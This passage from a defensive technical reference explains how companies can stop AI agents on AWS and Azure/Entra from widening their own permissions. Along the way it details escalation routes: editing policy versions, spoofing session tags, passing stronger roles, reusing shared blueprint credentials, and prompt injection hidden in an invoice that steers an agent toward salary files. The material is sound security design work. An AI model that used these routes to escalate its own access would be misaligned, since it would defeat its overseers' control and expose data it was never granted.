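Under all three policies, somebody can still edit the ceilings and approve the requests. Saltzer and Schroeder objected to hierarchical control because nothing in the system checks the people at the top. A coding agent running under that person's login has the same unchecked power, so that person should keep the permissions to change ceilings in a separate administrator identity and never start an agent under it.

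## How AWS stops an agent from widening its access

A company has to combine several kinds of AWS policy to stop an agent from changing its own permissions, because no single setting does this. Together, the policies should block the agent from granting itself permissions directly, and block as many indirect ways of doing so as possible. *Agents at the center* (Albertson, 2026) quotes Neha Rungta, a director of applied science in AWS's identity team, as saying, "An agent should pick its plan, but definitely not its permissions."

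Suppose the company runs its invoice agent on AgentCore, AWS's platform for agents, under a role named agent-role-invoice. An agent on AgentCore has several identities, so the company first has to know which one to protect.

### The layers of an agent's identity

AWS separates four layers and recommends a different kind of limit for each:

| Layer | What it consists of | What the company limits there |
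|---|---|---|
| Agent | The workload identity, an entry in AgentCore's directory | Which stored credentials for outside services the agent can fetch |
| Service | The execution role, an ordinary IAM role | Everything the agent could ever do on AWS |
| Transaction | The session credentials for one call | What the current task needs |
| User | Facts about the user in a signed token | What this user may see |

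AgentCore's runtime service assumes the execution role and runs the agent with it. When the agent opens a file in a bucket, IAM checks that role and the session created from it. AWS explains that no runtime setting can narrow the role for a single call, so the company needs a broker or similar code to request narrower session credentials.

AWS's *Understanding workload identities* explains that the agent uses its workload identity to obtain tokens that give access to stored credentials, such as those for an outside calendar. AgentCore creates one workload identity automatically, and customers can create others by hand, for example to give one agent separate identities in different environments. A workload identity does not replace the execution role, so if the company gives the invoice and payroll agents separate workload identities but the same execution role, the invoice agent can still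 read salary records.

An engineer may not have chosen the agent's execution role. In accounts where the role manager feature is on, AgentCore attaches a role automatically unless the engineer selects "Customize", according to AWS's *IAM Permissions for AgentCore Runtime*. An administrator reviewing an agent should therefore first check which role it runs under.

### The attested identities of December 2026

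The 100 copies of the invoice agent that run at the end of the month cannot be told apart by their execution role. The signed tokens that AWS already offered for logging in to outside services have the same weakness. In an example token from AWS, the subject is the role MyAppRole, so every program running under that role would present the same subject.

The attested identities that AWS previewed in December 2026 distinguish the copies from one another. According to Biometric Update, a copy can also prove its identity to outside services with a signed token or a certificate in the SPIFFE format, an open standard for naming programs and proving those names.

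Once a policy relies on such an identity, the company has to protect the link between the identity and the code that runs under it. An agent that can deploy different code under a trusted workload's name might gain that workload's access without changing any policy. How easily it could do so depends on which facts the hosting service certifies.

It is unclear whether "IAM for Agents", a name AWS used in its 1 December keynote, refers to this preview. ITPro uses the name for a service that gives every agent and sub-agent a verifiable identity. inside-it.ch's *AWS will KI-Agenten von der Leine lassen* adds that the identity is cryptographically verifiable and means the agent doesn't have to use an employee's permissions. Both descriptions fit the attested identities, but Biometric Update describes the preview without using the name.

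According to KBY Technologies, Amazon's briefing lists IAM for Agents and EKS Workload Identity as separate launches. EKS is AWS's service for running software in containers, and the preview that Biometric Update describes covers both EKS and AgentCore. Amazon also promises in the briefing that an agent will have "no more access than the person it's working for". That sounds more like the IAM Credential Broker, the preview that lets agents use outside services with a user's permissions. The most likely reading is that IAM for Agents is a broad label that includes the attested identities and that EKS Workload Identity is the part for containers, but none of these accounts confirms this.

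### How AWS combines its policies

For a request within one account, the general rule from the start of this reference takes a more specific form on AWS:

**allowed = (no policy denies it) AND (the agent's policies allow it) AND (the SCP, the permissions boundary and any session policy all allow it)**

If the role has no permissions boundary, IAM skips that part of the test. An organisation that turns on SCPs starts with one that allows everything, so SCPs restrict nothing until somebody adds a deny or replaces that default. When SCPs apply at several levels, such as the whole organisation, a department and a single account, every level has to allow the request.

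AWS also has resource control policies, which limit the access allowed to a resource. AWS recommends them because they apply to any caller, including one from outside the organisation, whereas an SCP limits only the organisation's own principals.

The rule has exceptions because some resources have policies of their own. A bucket policy, for example, can open the payroll bucket to a principal whose own policies never mention it. How far the agent's ceilings still apply depends on whom the bucket policy names:

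| Whom the bucket policy names | Must the agent's own policies allow the request? | Does it fail if the boundary or session policy omits it? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's role, in the same account | no | yes |
| One session of that role, in the same account | no | no |
| The whole account | yes | yes |
| The agent's role, from another account | yes | yes |

An explicit deny still blocks the request in all four cases, and so does an SCP that omits it.

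The row about a single session is the dangerous one because a session's full name consists of the role's name and a session name, and the program that starts the session usually chooses the session name. If an administrator once opened the payroll bucket to a session named "migration" under the invoice role, anyone who can start a session under that role and call it "migration" can now read salary files, even though the role's boundary covers only invoices. The boundary limits what the agent's own policies can grant, but not what a bucket policy grants to a named session, although AWS describes a boundary as a maximum that an agent can't exceed even if its policies change.

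Trust policies (the documents that define a role's trust relationship) and encryption key policies are stricter. The agent's own policies cannot give it access to a role or key unless the policy on that role or key also allows it. The company can use this to protect its most sensitive data. If it encrypts the salary files with a key whose policy allows only the payroll role, the invoice agent cannot read them even with full access to the bucket.

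### Blocking changes to the agent's own role

The company can now build the protection, beginning with changes that the agent might make to its own role. AWS has separate operations for each kind of change:

| What the agent might change | Operations to deny |
|---|---|
| The policies on its role | AttachRolePolicy, PutRolePolicy, DetachRolePolicy, DeleteRolePolicy |
| The content of a shared policy | CreatePolicyVersion, SetDefaultPolicyVersion |
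| Its permissions boundary | PutRolePermissionsBoundary, DeleteRolePermissionsBoundary |
| Who may take on its role | UpdateAssumeRolePolicy |
| Its tags | TagRole, UntagRole |

The list includes removing policies, since one of them might contain an explicit deny.

On AWS, a *managed policy* is a separate object that many roles can use. It keeps up to five versions, and the default version is the one in force. An agent that can add a version and make it the default changes the permissions of every role that uses the policy. A deny that covers only agent-role-invoice would miss this, because the agent's request changes the policy and not the role. A permissions boundary is also a managed policy, so an agent that could edit it could loosen the boundary without removing it.

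The company can deny the invoice agent every IAM operation. The list matters for an agent like the build agent, which needs some IAM operations to do its work.

### Limits on passing and assuming roles

An agent that can't change its own role might use a stronger one. AWS controls this with two permissions.

`iam:PassRole` is the permission to assign a role to an AWS service. When an agent starts a server and specifies a role for it, AWS checks whether the agent may pass that role. Without this check, the repair agent could start a server under the payroll role and use it to read salaries. The company can allow the agent to pass only one named role, and only to one named service.

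AWS makes this check when somebody attaches the role, not each time the role's permissions are used. In the earlier example, the installation function already had the deployment role, so the repair agent could still use that role by editing the function's code. An agent could also gain wider access by sending commands to a server that is already running under a stronger role. To prevent this, the company has to deny the agent the operations that change or control the workload itself.

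`sts:AssumeRole` lets a principal take on a role directly. An explicit deny on this permission stops the agent from doing so. Leaving the permission out of the agent's policies is not enough, because another role in the same account can admit the agent through a trust policy that names the agent's role, even if the agent's own policies never mention that other role.

The deny doesn't cover a related operation, AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity, which accepts a token from an outside login service instead of AWS credentials, so IAM has no agent role to check. Only the target role's trust policy can keep out an agent that has obtained such a token.

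Deployment tools can give an agent both permissions at once. According to AWS, the command that deploys projects to AgentCore may need to pass or create roles. If the account is already set up, the identity that runs the command must be able to take on separate deployment roles. A coding agent that runs this command with an engineer's login can use those roles for other purposes. AWS advises customers to limit broad deployment permissions to development and testing, and to write narrow policies for the deployment roles in production.

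### A trust policy for one workload

The invoice role needs a trust policy of its own, so that no other program can use it. AWS's sample for AgentCore amounts to this:

**allow if (the caller is the AgentCore service) AND (it is working for this account) AND (it is working for any AgentCore resource in this region)**

The account condition prevents the confused deputy problem. Without it, a stranger with an AWS account might get AgentCore to use the company's role for the stranger's agent.

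The last condition is broader than the invoice agent needs, because it accepts every AgentCore resource the company has in that region. An engineer who can deploy a new agent and pass the invoice role to it can run any code with access to the invoices. The company can replace the wildcard with the invoice agent's own runtime, but should test the change first because AWS's sample does not include this narrower form. If a broker issues the agent's credentials, the trust policy should allow only the broker to assume the role.

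The permissions boundary on the invoice role limits what a program can do after taking on the role, but not who may take it on. The trust policy controls that, so a company that leaves the trust policy open hasn't limited who can use the role, however carefully it wrote the boundary.

### An SCP that the account cannot edit

All the denies so far apply to requests from the agent. They don't restrict the deployment role or a hurried engineer, either of whom could still give the agent new permissions. An SCP can restrict everyone in the account at once:

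**deny if (the request changes an agent's role or its boundary) AND (the caller is not the security team's role)**

The company can recognise the agents' roles by their names, since AWS suggests starting each one with "agent-role-".

This SCP blocks the repair agent's earlier route to the payroll bucket at the third step, when the deployment role tries to change the agent's permissions.

The agent's planted code could instead give the deployment role itself access to the payroll bucket and copy the salary files to a place the agent can read. The SCP would not block this because no agent's role changes, so the company still has to stop the agent from editing the function.

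Administrators inside the account can't edit the SCP; only the organisation's *management account*, or an account it has delegated the task to, can. SCPs stop applying to an account that leaves the organisation, so the SCP should also block the account from leaving. The security team's role then becomes the most valuable target in the account, so its trust policy should not let any agent, or any program an agent can edit, assume the role.

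### When a tag decides who counts as an agent

The SCP that AWS suggests for keeping agents out of human roles recognises agents by a tag, which makes the tag an identity binding.

Even if nobody forgets or removes the tag on a role, it can differ from the tag that IAM checks. When a program takes on a role, it can pass *session tags*, which last as long as the session. If a session tag has the same key as a tag on the role, the session tag wins:

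| | Value of the PrincipalType tag |
|---|---|
| On the role | Agent |
| In the session request | Human |
| In the policy check | Human |

A rule that denies any principal whose tag value is "Agent" would not block this session, and the role's own tag would look correct to anyone who checked it.

A caller can pass session tags only if the role's trust policy also allows the `sts:TagSession` operation. AWS's sample trust policy for AgentCore doesn't allow it, so this trick doesn't work on a role with exactly that policy. But AWS also advises customers who run their own tool servers to mark AI sessions with session tags, which requires `sts:TagSession`. Those customers can add a condition to the trust policy that accepts only the value "Agent" for that key. They also have to trust the server's code, as AWS acknowledges, because whoever starts the session sets the tags.

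One page of AWS's guidance suggests the tag `PrincipalType: Agent` for agent roles, another suggests `Usage: Agent`, and AWS's examples for tool servers mark sessions with `AccessType: AI`. If two teams in the company follow different pages, an SCP that checks for one tag will miss the other team's agents.

A role's name is a safer basis for the rule, because nobody can rename an existing role and session tags don't affect the role name that IAM checks. An SCP could therefore block any caller whose role name begins with "agent-role-", but it would miss an agent whose role was created with a different name. The SCP can block those agents too by letting only a short list of approved callers assume human roles. An agent is then refused even if someone forgot to name or tag its role correctly.

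### One policy and four requests

The following permissions boundary for the invoice agent covers only reading invoices, to keep the example short. A real one would also include the supplier list and the payments table.

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "s3:GetObject",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::incoming-invoices/*"
    },
    {
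      "Effect": "Deny",
      "Action": ["iam:*", "sts:AssumeRole"],
      "Resource": "*"
    }
  ]
}
```

The first statement limits the agent to fetching files from the invoice bucket. The second denies every IAM operation, including passing roles, and stops the agent from taking on another role with AssumeRole.

Suppose an engineer attaches AWS's ready-made administrator policy to the agent's role to fix an access error. The agent's own policies now allow everything. The SCP allows all four of the following requests, and there is no session policy:

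| Request | Agent's own policies | Boundary | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read invoice-4417.pdf | allow | allows | yes |
| Read a salary file | allow | omits | no |
| Remove the agent's own boundary | allow | denies | no |
| Read a salary file that the bucket's policy opens to the agent's current session | allow | omits | yes |

Despite the engineer's mistake, the request for a salary file still fails because the boundary does not include the payroll bucket. The explicit deny blocks the attempt to remove the boundary, and would still block it if someone later widened the first statement to cover all operations.

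The last request succeeds because the bucket's policy names the session directly, and the boundary can't block such a request just by not allowing it. The company can block it by adding a third statement that denies every storage request outside the invoice bucket.

### Letting an agent create roles

The build agent has to create roles, so the company can't deny it every IAM operation. The company might instead try to restrict the agent to creating roles whose names begin with "test-".

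A policy that AWS publishes shows why names are not enough. For customers who want the AgentCore console to create execution roles automatically, AWS lists three permissions to add:

- creating roles whose names begin with a fixed prefix
- creating policies whose names begin with another fixed prefix
- attaching those policies to those roles

These permissions don't limit what a policy may contain. A principal that holds them could write a policy that allows everything, give it the expected name and attach it to a new role. It could also name itself in the role's trust policy, which is enough to assume a role in the same account. It would then have administrator access unless another policy prevented it. AWS intends these permissions for people who use its console, but a coding agent running under such a person's login would have them too.

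A permissions boundary limits the content as well as the name. IAM lets a policy check which boundary a role has, through a condition called `iam:PermissionsBoundary`. The company can write a boundary named test-ceiling, which covers only test databases and test servers, and set these rules for the build agent:

| Request by the build agent | Rule |
|---|---|
| Create a role | Allow only if the new role has test-ceiling |
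| Add or remove a policy on a role | Allow only if the role has test-ceiling |
| Replace or remove any role's boundary | Deny |
| Edit test-ceiling itself | Deny |
| Change a role's trust policy | Allow only for roles that begin with "test-" |
| Pass a role to a service | Allow only for roles that begin with "test-", and only to the services the tests use |

The build agent needs a boundary too, and it is simpler to give it a separate one containing the six rules than to reuse test-ceiling. Test-ceiling can then leave out IAM operations, so a test service can run its tests but can't create or change any role. If the build agent ran under test-ceiling, that boundary would have to allow creating roles, and every test service could then create them too. The company would have to repeat all six rules inside test-ceiling to stop a test role from escaping the ceiling by creating a role without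 it.

Test-ceiling should also leave out operations that edit resource policies, such as bucket policies, except on test resources. Otherwise a test role could write a bucket policy that grants access to one of its own sessions, and that access would work even if the ceiling did not allow it.

### Agents that run under an engineer's role

A boundary works well on a role that only an agent uses. If a coding agent runs under an engineer's own role, a boundary on that role restricts the engineer as much as the agent. If the company denied the role all IAM changes, an engineer whose job is to set up services couldn't do that job.

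The company can treat the two differently when the agent goes through a tool server that AWS operates, because AWS adds a marker to those requests. AWS gives a policy that refuses to delete files when the marker is present. The same condition would work for permission changes:

**deny if (the request changes permissions) AND (it came through a tool server that AWS operates)**

The engineer could then attach a policy by hand, but the agent could not attach one through the server. This works only for agents without shell access, because shell commands don't carry the marker.

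AWS also advises companies to create narrower roles for coding agents and tell developers to use them. The developer specifies the role in a settings file on the laptop, so an agent that can edit the file may be able to switch to a stronger role. An agent with a shell may not need to edit the file, since AWS's command-line program lets the user choose any login stored on the machine. The narrow role reliably limits the agent only if the agent can't reach the stronger credentials, for example because it runs in a container without them.

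Companies also have to configure their logs to catch these attempts. AWS classifies requests that pass through its tool servers as *data events*, which CloudTrail doesn't record unless the customer turns them on. An alarm based only on the default log could miss a permission change that an agent made through such a server.

### Where the protection stops

SCPs don't apply to the management account, so an agent that runs there can edit the organisation's SCPs if its role has the right permissions. The company should not run agents in that account or let agents elsewhere assume a role in it.

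SCPs also don't apply to *service-linked roles*, which AWS services use to do their own work in a customer's account. An agent can't take on such a role, because the role's trust policy allows only the service to use it. But the agent may be able to configure the service and so influence what it does under that role. If an SCP forbids an operation that a service can carry out under its service-linked role, the administrator has to check whether any agent can make the service do it.

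Policy changes take time to spread because AWS copies them to many computers around the world. An administrator who adds a deny during an incident can't assume it works immediately. If the change took ten seconds to arrive and the agent made ten requests a second, 100 requests would get through under the old rules. The same delay can make a new permission fail at first, and an agent might try to work around the failure.

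Sessions that have already begun continue after an engineer changes the role's trust policy, because IAM checks that policy only when a session starts. Customers can allow sessions of up to 12 hours. If an attacker starts a 12-hour session at 2:00 p.m. and an engineer closes the trust policy at 2:05, the attacker can keep using the role until 2:00 a.m. A new deny in the role's permissions policies, boundary or SCPs does apply to running sessions once it has propagated, because IAM checks those at every request.

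To end those sessions, an administrator can give the role a policy that denies every request from sessions that began before a given time. The AWS console has a button for this. The policy stops all 100 copies of the invoice agent, including the 99 that nobody attacked, and they have to start new sessions to continue. The administrator should close the trust policy first and wait for the change to spread. Otherwise the attacker could start a session after the cut-off time, which the deny policy would not block.

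## How Azure and Microsoft Entra stop an agent from widening its access

On Azure, the company would have to protect the invoice agent's permissions in two systems. Microsoft Entra, the identity service, stores the identities of the company's users, applications and agents. Its roles and permissions let a principal reset passwords, register applications or appoint administrators. Azure role-based access control (Azure RBAC) controls access to resources such as storage accounts, databases and servers. An agent with no permissions in one system may still have extensive permissions in the other.

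An agent can also use one system to gain access in the other. Administrators can assign Azure roles to groups, and Entra keeps the lists of group members. Suppose the company has given a group named payroll-readers access to the salary files. An agent that can edit group membership in Entra can add itself to that group and read the files, although nobody has changed a role in Azure. A Global Administrator, the most powerful role in Entra, can go further and take the right to manage access in every Azure subscription the organisation has. (A subscription is roughly what AWS calls an account.)

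### Twenty identities and one credential

Entra Agent ID is the part of Entra that gives agents their own identities. It has been generally available since about the start of May 2026, judging by the documentation changes in Entra Diff's *Service Dependencies* (2026). Microsoft still marks the admin centre wizard for creating blueprints and agent identities as a preview.

Each agent identity has its own permissions but logs in through the token exchange that Compass Security described, which starts with the blueprint's credential. In its description of blueprints, Microsoft says that each agent has its own credentials, then explains that the company configures them on the blueprint.

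Datadog's *Entra Agent ID* (2026) shows the weak point of this exchange. In its first request, the program sends the blueprint's credential and the ID of the agent it will act as, and it eventually receives an access token with that agent's permissions. Anyone who has the blueprint's credential can send a different agent's ID in that request.

Suppose the company creates 20 agents from one blueprint and gives each of them four permissions that no other agent has. The damage from a theft depends on what the attacker steals:

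| | One agent's access token | The blueprint's credential |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identities the attacker can use | 1 | 20 |
| Permissions the attacker can use | 4 | 80 |
| When the attacker loses the ability to get new tokens | at once | when the company removes the credential or disables the blueprint |

If the blueprint had the maximum of 250 agent identities, the 80 permissions would become 1,000. Separate identities still help against prompt injection, but not against the theft of the credential they share. If the company split the agents into four blueprints of five, one stolen credential would reach 20 permissions instead of 80, but the company would have four credentials to look after. It makes sense to group agents by how sensitive their work is, so that nobody can reach the payroll agent through the support agent's blueprint.

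The agent should also be unable to read the credential. If the credential is in a settings file that the invoice agent can open, hidden text in an invoice could lead the agent to request a token for the payroll agent. Microsoft offers a helper program, called a sidecar, that runs next to the agent and fetches tokens for it. In Microsoft's examples, the caller names the agent identity in its request, so the company has to make sure that each sidecar serves only one agent's ID. Otherwise, the invoice agent could request the payroll agent's token from the sidecar.

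If the company buys an agent from a vendor, the credential may belong to a blueprint in the vendor's tenant, where the company can neither see nor replace it. An attacker who breaks into the vendor's tenant can then act as the agent in the company's tenant. Datadog compares this to the Midnight Blizzard attack, in which the attackers used a compromised application in one tenant to gain high privileges in another. The company can ask the vendor for a version of the blueprint to install in its own tenant. Otherwise, it should grant the agent only what it would be willing to grant the vendor.

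### Permissions inherited from the blueprint

Agents can also receive permissions through the blueprint. The blueprint has a representative in each tenant that uses it, called the *blueprint principal*, and an agent inherits a permission under this condition:

**inherited = (the blueprint marks the permission as inheritable) AND (an administrator has granted it to the blueprint principal)**

The company can list up to 40 inheritable permissions for each of at most ten services, or it can make all permissions for a service inheritable. Microsoft recommends starting with a short list. If the company makes all email permissions inheritable and later grants the blueprint principal permission to read mail because the support agent needs it, the other 19 agents get that permission too.

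A reviewer can easily miss these permissions because they don't appear on the agent identity. Compass Security explains that the reviewer has to check both the blueprint's settings and the blueprint principal's grants. Microsoft's documentation describes inheritance as covering *delegated permissions*, which an agent uses together with a signed-in user. But in Compass Security's tests, an agent also inherited an *application permission*, which it could use without any user. This is more serious because no user's own access limits what the agent can do.

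If the company disables only the invoice agent, an attacker who has the blueprint's credential can use the blueprint to create another agent identity that inherits the same permissions. The company has to disable the blueprint as well.

Conditional Access, Entra's system of rules for issuing tokens, offers some protection here. Microsoft says these rules don't apply when a blueprint gets a token to create identities, but they do apply when an agent identity requests a token for a resource. If a rule admits only approved agents, the attacker could still create the new agent, but the rule should stop that agent from logging in. Rules aimed at agent identities don't cover on-behalf-of access, where Entra evaluates the user instead.

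### What Microsoft blocks for every agent

Entra limits the roles and permissions any agent can hold, and customers can't turn these limits off. According to Microsoft, nobody can make an agent a Global Administrator, a Privileged Role Administrator or a User Administrator, or add it to a group that is eligible for Entra roles. Microsoft also blocks agents from having some permissions in Microsoft Graph, the interface programs use to read and change Entra and Microsoft 365, and even an administrator can't consent to them for an agent. The blocked permissions include Application.ReadWrite.All, which covers every application in the tenant, and User.ReadWrite.All, which covers every user account.

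This is a list of exceptions, so an agent can hold whatever Microsoft has not put on it. Compass Security, in research it published in June 2026, tried to assign 1,041 permissions across 79 services to an agent identity. Entra blocked 97 of them, about 9%, and allowed 944. Many of the 944 may be harmless, but Compass Security classed six of the Graph permissions as dangerous enough to threaten the whole tenant. Two of them show how the list can fail:

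- Application.ReadUpdate.All does much of what the blocked Application.ReadWrite.All does. An agent that holds it can add a credential to an existing application and then log in as that application.
- RoleAssignmentSchedule.ReadWrite.Directory lets an agent assign Entra roles. Compass Security took the part of an attacker who controlled a blueprint owner's account. It logged in as an agent with this permission and made the owner's account a Global Administrator.

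In the second case, the agent gave the Global Administrator role to a person's account. This didn't violate the ban on making an agent a Global Administrator, because limits on the roles an agent can hold don't restrict which roles it can give to others.

The July instalment of Datadog's *Entra Agent ID* (2026) describes another family of permissions that an agent could still receive at that time. Their names begin with UserAuthMethod, and they let the agent change the login credentials of any user in the tenant. Compass Security spent about two weeks on its tests and warns that the product is changing quickly, so a company should repeat the checks that matter to it.

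Some powerful Entra roles also remain available to agents. The June version of Microsoft's list includes Exchange Administrator, Azure DevOps Administrator and Windows 365 Administrator. Compass Security notes that Windows 365 Administrator can manage security groups, which an agent would need to do to add itself to payroll-readers.

The same list includes AI Administrator, and in Compass Security's tests that role could add credentials to blueprints. If the role works the same way for agents as for people, an agent that holds it can take over the other agents in the tenant.

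In June, nobody could assign an agent a custom role, which is a set of permissions that the company puts together itself. Microsoft has since changed its documentation to allow this, according to Entra Diff's *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a page of machine-written summaries of Microsoft's changes. Datadog warns that a custom role can include permission to update blueprint credentials, so the company should check that no custom role it gives an agent includes that permission.

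### Who can take over a blueprint

Because one credential opens every identity under a blueprint, the right to add a credential is the most important one to protect. Compass Security ran about 460 tests of which roles, owners and Graph permissions could change agent objects, and only 60 succeeded. Four kinds of principal could add a credential to a blueprint:

- the blueprint's owners
- holders of the Agent ID Administrator role
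- holders of the AI Administrator role
- applications with the Graph permission AgentIdentityBlueprint.AddRemoveCreds.All or AgentIdentityBlueprint.ReadWrite.All

Owners are the easiest to overlook. A developer who creates a blueprint becomes its owner, and a tenant-wide setting can let any user create one. Suppose a junior developer creates the blueprint for the reporting agent, and a year later the company gives that agent access to salary totals. The developer can add a secret to the blueprint, log in as the agent and read the totals, even though nobody gave the developer access to them. A coding agent that runs under the developer's login can do the same.

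Microsoft also offers a setup process in which an AI coding agent creates blueprints and configures their credentials. To do this, the coding agent needs permissions that the company should keep from agents. A company that uses the process should run it under a temporary login and check the blueprint's owners and credentials afterwards.

Sponsors, who answer for an agent's purpose, are less of a risk because in the tests they could add other sponsors but had no technical control over the agent. It is less clear what Cloud Application Administrators can do, because Microsoft lists that role among those that manage agent identities, while Compass Security found that it could not control them.

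### Role assignments on Azure resources

Microsoft limits agent identities in Entra but has no equivalent limits for Azure resources. Compass Security found no Azure role that was blocked for agent identities. It could assign them even Owner, which allows everything within its scope.

Microsoft's *az role assignment* shows that a role assignment can have a condition as well as a principal, role and scope. The scope can be a single resource, a *resource group* (a named set of resources), a subscription, or a *management group*, which contains several subscriptions. A role assigned at one level also applies to everything below it. For the invoice agent, the company would assign a reading role only on the container that holds the invoices.

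An agent that can write role assignments can give itself any role within the same scope, so this right is the Azure equivalent of being able to edit one's own policy. Owner and User Access Administrator both include it. Journey of the Geek's *Azure Authorization* recommends giving deployment pipelines a narrower role that lets them create, change and delete role assignments but not edit Azure Policy or the contents of roles. Unless a condition restricts those assignments, a pipeline with this role can still make itself Owner with one extra request.

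A condition can restrict which roles a principal may assign and to whom. The build agent, which sets up 40 test environments a day with three identities each, has to make 120 role assignments. The company might consider these conditions:

| Condition on the build agent's right to assign roles | What the agent can still do |
|---|---|
| None | Give itself Owner |
| Only the two test roles | Give itself a test role |
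| Only to listed identities | Give a listed identity Owner |
| Only the two test roles, only to listed identities | Give a listed identity a test role |

The last condition is the strictest, but the company can't list 120 identities that don't exist yet. The company could allow any recipient of the type "service principal", but agent identities are a kind of service principal, so this would probably include the build agent. The second condition is good enough if the company also limits the scope to a resource group that contains only test systems. The build agent could then give itself a test role, but this wouldn't widen its access outside the test systems.

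The company could also avoid most of these assignments. An administrator could create three identities once, give them their test roles, and let the build agent attach them to each new environment. The agent would then not need permission to assign roles. But all 40 environments would share the same three identities, so a fault in one environment could affect data in the others.

A condition checks a role's ID but not its permissions. If the build agent can edit the definition of a test role, it can add permissions to the role and then assign it, and the condition will still allow the assignment. Conditions should also cover deleting role assignments. An agent can't gain access by deleting one, because role assignments only grant access, but it could lock the administrators out.

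### Why an excluded action is not a deny

An Azure role can exclude actions by listing them in a field called `notActions`. The Contributor role, for example, allows its holder to manage almost any resource but excludes writing role assignments. Journey of the Geek explains that the field only subtracts actions from that one role, and Azure adds up everything a principal's roles allow, so another role can still grant an excluded action. Tenable, a security vendor, gives the same warning.

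**allowed = (at least one of the principal's roles includes the action) AND (no deny assignment blocks it)**

If the invoice agent's role excludes deletion and an engineer gives it a second role that includes deletion, the agent can delete invoices.

Azure's version of an explicit deny is a *deny assignment*, a separate record that blocks certain actions for certain principals within a scope, whatever roles they hold. Microsoft's material conflicts on whether customers can create one directly. The December 2025 version of *List Azure deny assignments* says that they can't and that Azure creates and manages all of them. But in May 2026 Microsoft added a PowerShell command for creating them. According to the *Az 16.0.0* release notes, the command can block write, delete and action operations for one user or service principal, or for everyone except those on a list. *Remove-AzDenyAssignment*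 documents a matching command for removing them, and *Az.Resources* still listed both commands in its 31 August release.

The commands depend on a preview interface, which some customers can't use. On 2 May, a customer reported on Microsoft's question site that Azure had rejected their request because it did not allow deny assignments for that subscription (Dev_Admin, 2026, *deploying Microsoft.Authorization/denyAssignments@2024-07-01-preview at resource group scope using ARM/Bicep*). Microsoft's *What's new in Azure RBAC documentation*, which covers the period up to July 2026, includes no announcement of the feature. For now, it is sensible to try the command in one's own subscription and not to build a design that depends on it.

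Where these deny assignments work, the company could use one to stop the invoice agent from writing role assignments, even if a hurried engineer made the agent Owner. The operations listed in the release notes don't include reading, so a deny assignment would not keep the agent out of the salary files. Customers can remove these deny assignments, so the company would also have to block the agent from removing them.

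### Deployment stacks and Azure Policy

Customers can already create deny assignments indirectly through a *deployment stack*, a set of resources installed and managed together. When an administrator creates a stack with deny settings, Azure adds a deny assignment that can stop other principals from changing or deleting the stack's resources. The company could put the invoice agent's identity, its storage account and its existing role assignments into a stack and exempt only a deployment identity. Before relying on this, the company should test whether the settings also stop someone from adding a *new* role assignment on the storage account. It also has to prevent the agent from changing the stack itself, since anyone who can update the stack can loosen the settings.

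Azure Policy works differently. It compares a request to create or change a resource with the company's rules, and it can refuse requests that break them. A role assignment counts as a resource for this purpose, so the company could write the following rule:

**deny if (the request creates a role assignment) AND (the recipient is one of the company's agents) AND (the role is not on the list of roles approved for agents)**

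Like an AWS service control policy, the rule applies to whoever makes the request, including the hurried engineer and the deployment role that the repair agent hijacked earlier. If the company sets the rule at a management group, administrators of a single subscription can't edit it.

The rule applies only to agents on the company's list, so the company has to keep that list up to date. The rule also does not remove existing role assignments. If the invoice agent was already Owner when the company introduced the rule, it stays Owner until somebody removes the assignment. The rule does not cover group membership either. An agent that joins payroll-readers gains access without a new role assignment, so Azure Policy does not check the change.

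### Managed identities and federated credentials

An agent that can't change its own roles may try to use an identity with more permissions. Azure provides *managed identities* for programs that run on its resources, such as servers. Azure keeps the credential and gives tokens to whatever runs on the resource, so nobody has to store a secret. A system-assigned identity belongs to one resource and is deleted with it. A user-assigned identity is a separate object that the company can attach to many resources.

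To start a server under the payroll service's user-assigned identity, an agent needs permission to create servers and permission to assign that identity. The second permission is the equivalent of PassRole on AWS. The Contributor role includes both, so it lets an agent use any user-assigned identity within its scope, even though the role looks safe because it can't write role assignments. Contributor also lets the agent run commands on an existing server and collect tokens for that server's identity.

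Microsoft is previewing a setting that lets an administrator limit an identity to certain types of resource, as described in Entra Diff's copy of the documentation, *Configure assignment restriction for user-assigned managed identities (preview)* (2026). If the payroll service runs as a web application, the company can limit its identity to web applications, and an agent can no longer attach it to a server. If the payroll service runs on a server itself, the setting has to allow servers, including the agent's. An identity with no restriction can be attached to any type of resource, and anyone who can update an identity can remove its restriction with a single command.

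A *federated credential* is a trust relationship in which Entra accepts a token from a named issuer, instead of a secret, as proof of a named program's identity. A blueprint can have one that trusts the managed identity of the server where the agents run. Datadog recommends federated credentials or certificates over secrets, which easily end up in code and settings files, and adds that Microsoft advises against secrets for privileged blueprints.

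A federated credential has no secret to steal, but an attacker who controls the trusted program can do as much as one who stole a secret. If all 20 agents run on the server that the blueprint trusts, and one of them can run shell commands there, that agent may be able to obtain the server's token and log in as any of the others. The company should let the blueprint trust only a small program that issues tokens, and run the agents somewhere else. An attacker who can change the blueprint can also add a federated credential that trusts their own program, and a search for leaked secrets would not find it.

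### Three attempts by the invoice agent

Suppose hidden text in an invoice tells the agent to get at the salary files. The agent has no role in Entra and doesn't own its blueprint. The payroll service has a user-assigned identity in the same subscription, without restrictions, and the company has set no denies or policy rules. The result depends on which Azure role the agent has:

| Attempt | Reading role on the invoices | Contributor on the subscription | Owner on the subscription |
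|---|---|---|---|
| Assign itself a role on the salary files | refused | refused | succeeds |
| Add a credential to its blueprint | refused | refused | refused |
| Start a server under the payroll identity | refused | succeeds | succeeds |

With the narrow role, all three attempts fail, but only because nothing allows them.

The Contributor role stops the agent from granting itself permissions, but the agent can still use the payroll identity. It may not need that identity, because Contributor also lets it fetch a storage account's access keys, which give access to every file in the account. The company can turn off key access for the account that holds the salary files.

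Even Azure's Owner role doesn't let the agent add a credential to its blueprint, because the blueprint belongs to Entra. The agent could add one if it had the AI Administrator role or ran under the login of the blueprint's owner. An agent with the Contributor role might also be able to log in as the blueprint without adding a credential. If the blueprint trusts a server in the subscription, the agent can run commands on that server and log in from there. Datadog advises companies to watch Entra's log for new credentials on blueprints, but this method wouldn't create an entry of that kind.

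### What Azure has in place of a permissions boundary

None of these tools lets a company put its own ceiling on a single identity, as a permissions boundary does on AWS. The company has to assemble its protection from several partial limits:

| Tool | What it limits | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's blocked list for agents | Which Entra roles and Graph permissions any agent can hold | generally available, as part of Agent ID |
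| Condition on a role assignment | Which roles one principal can assign, and to whom | generally available |
| Azure Policy | Which role assignments anyone can create | generally available |
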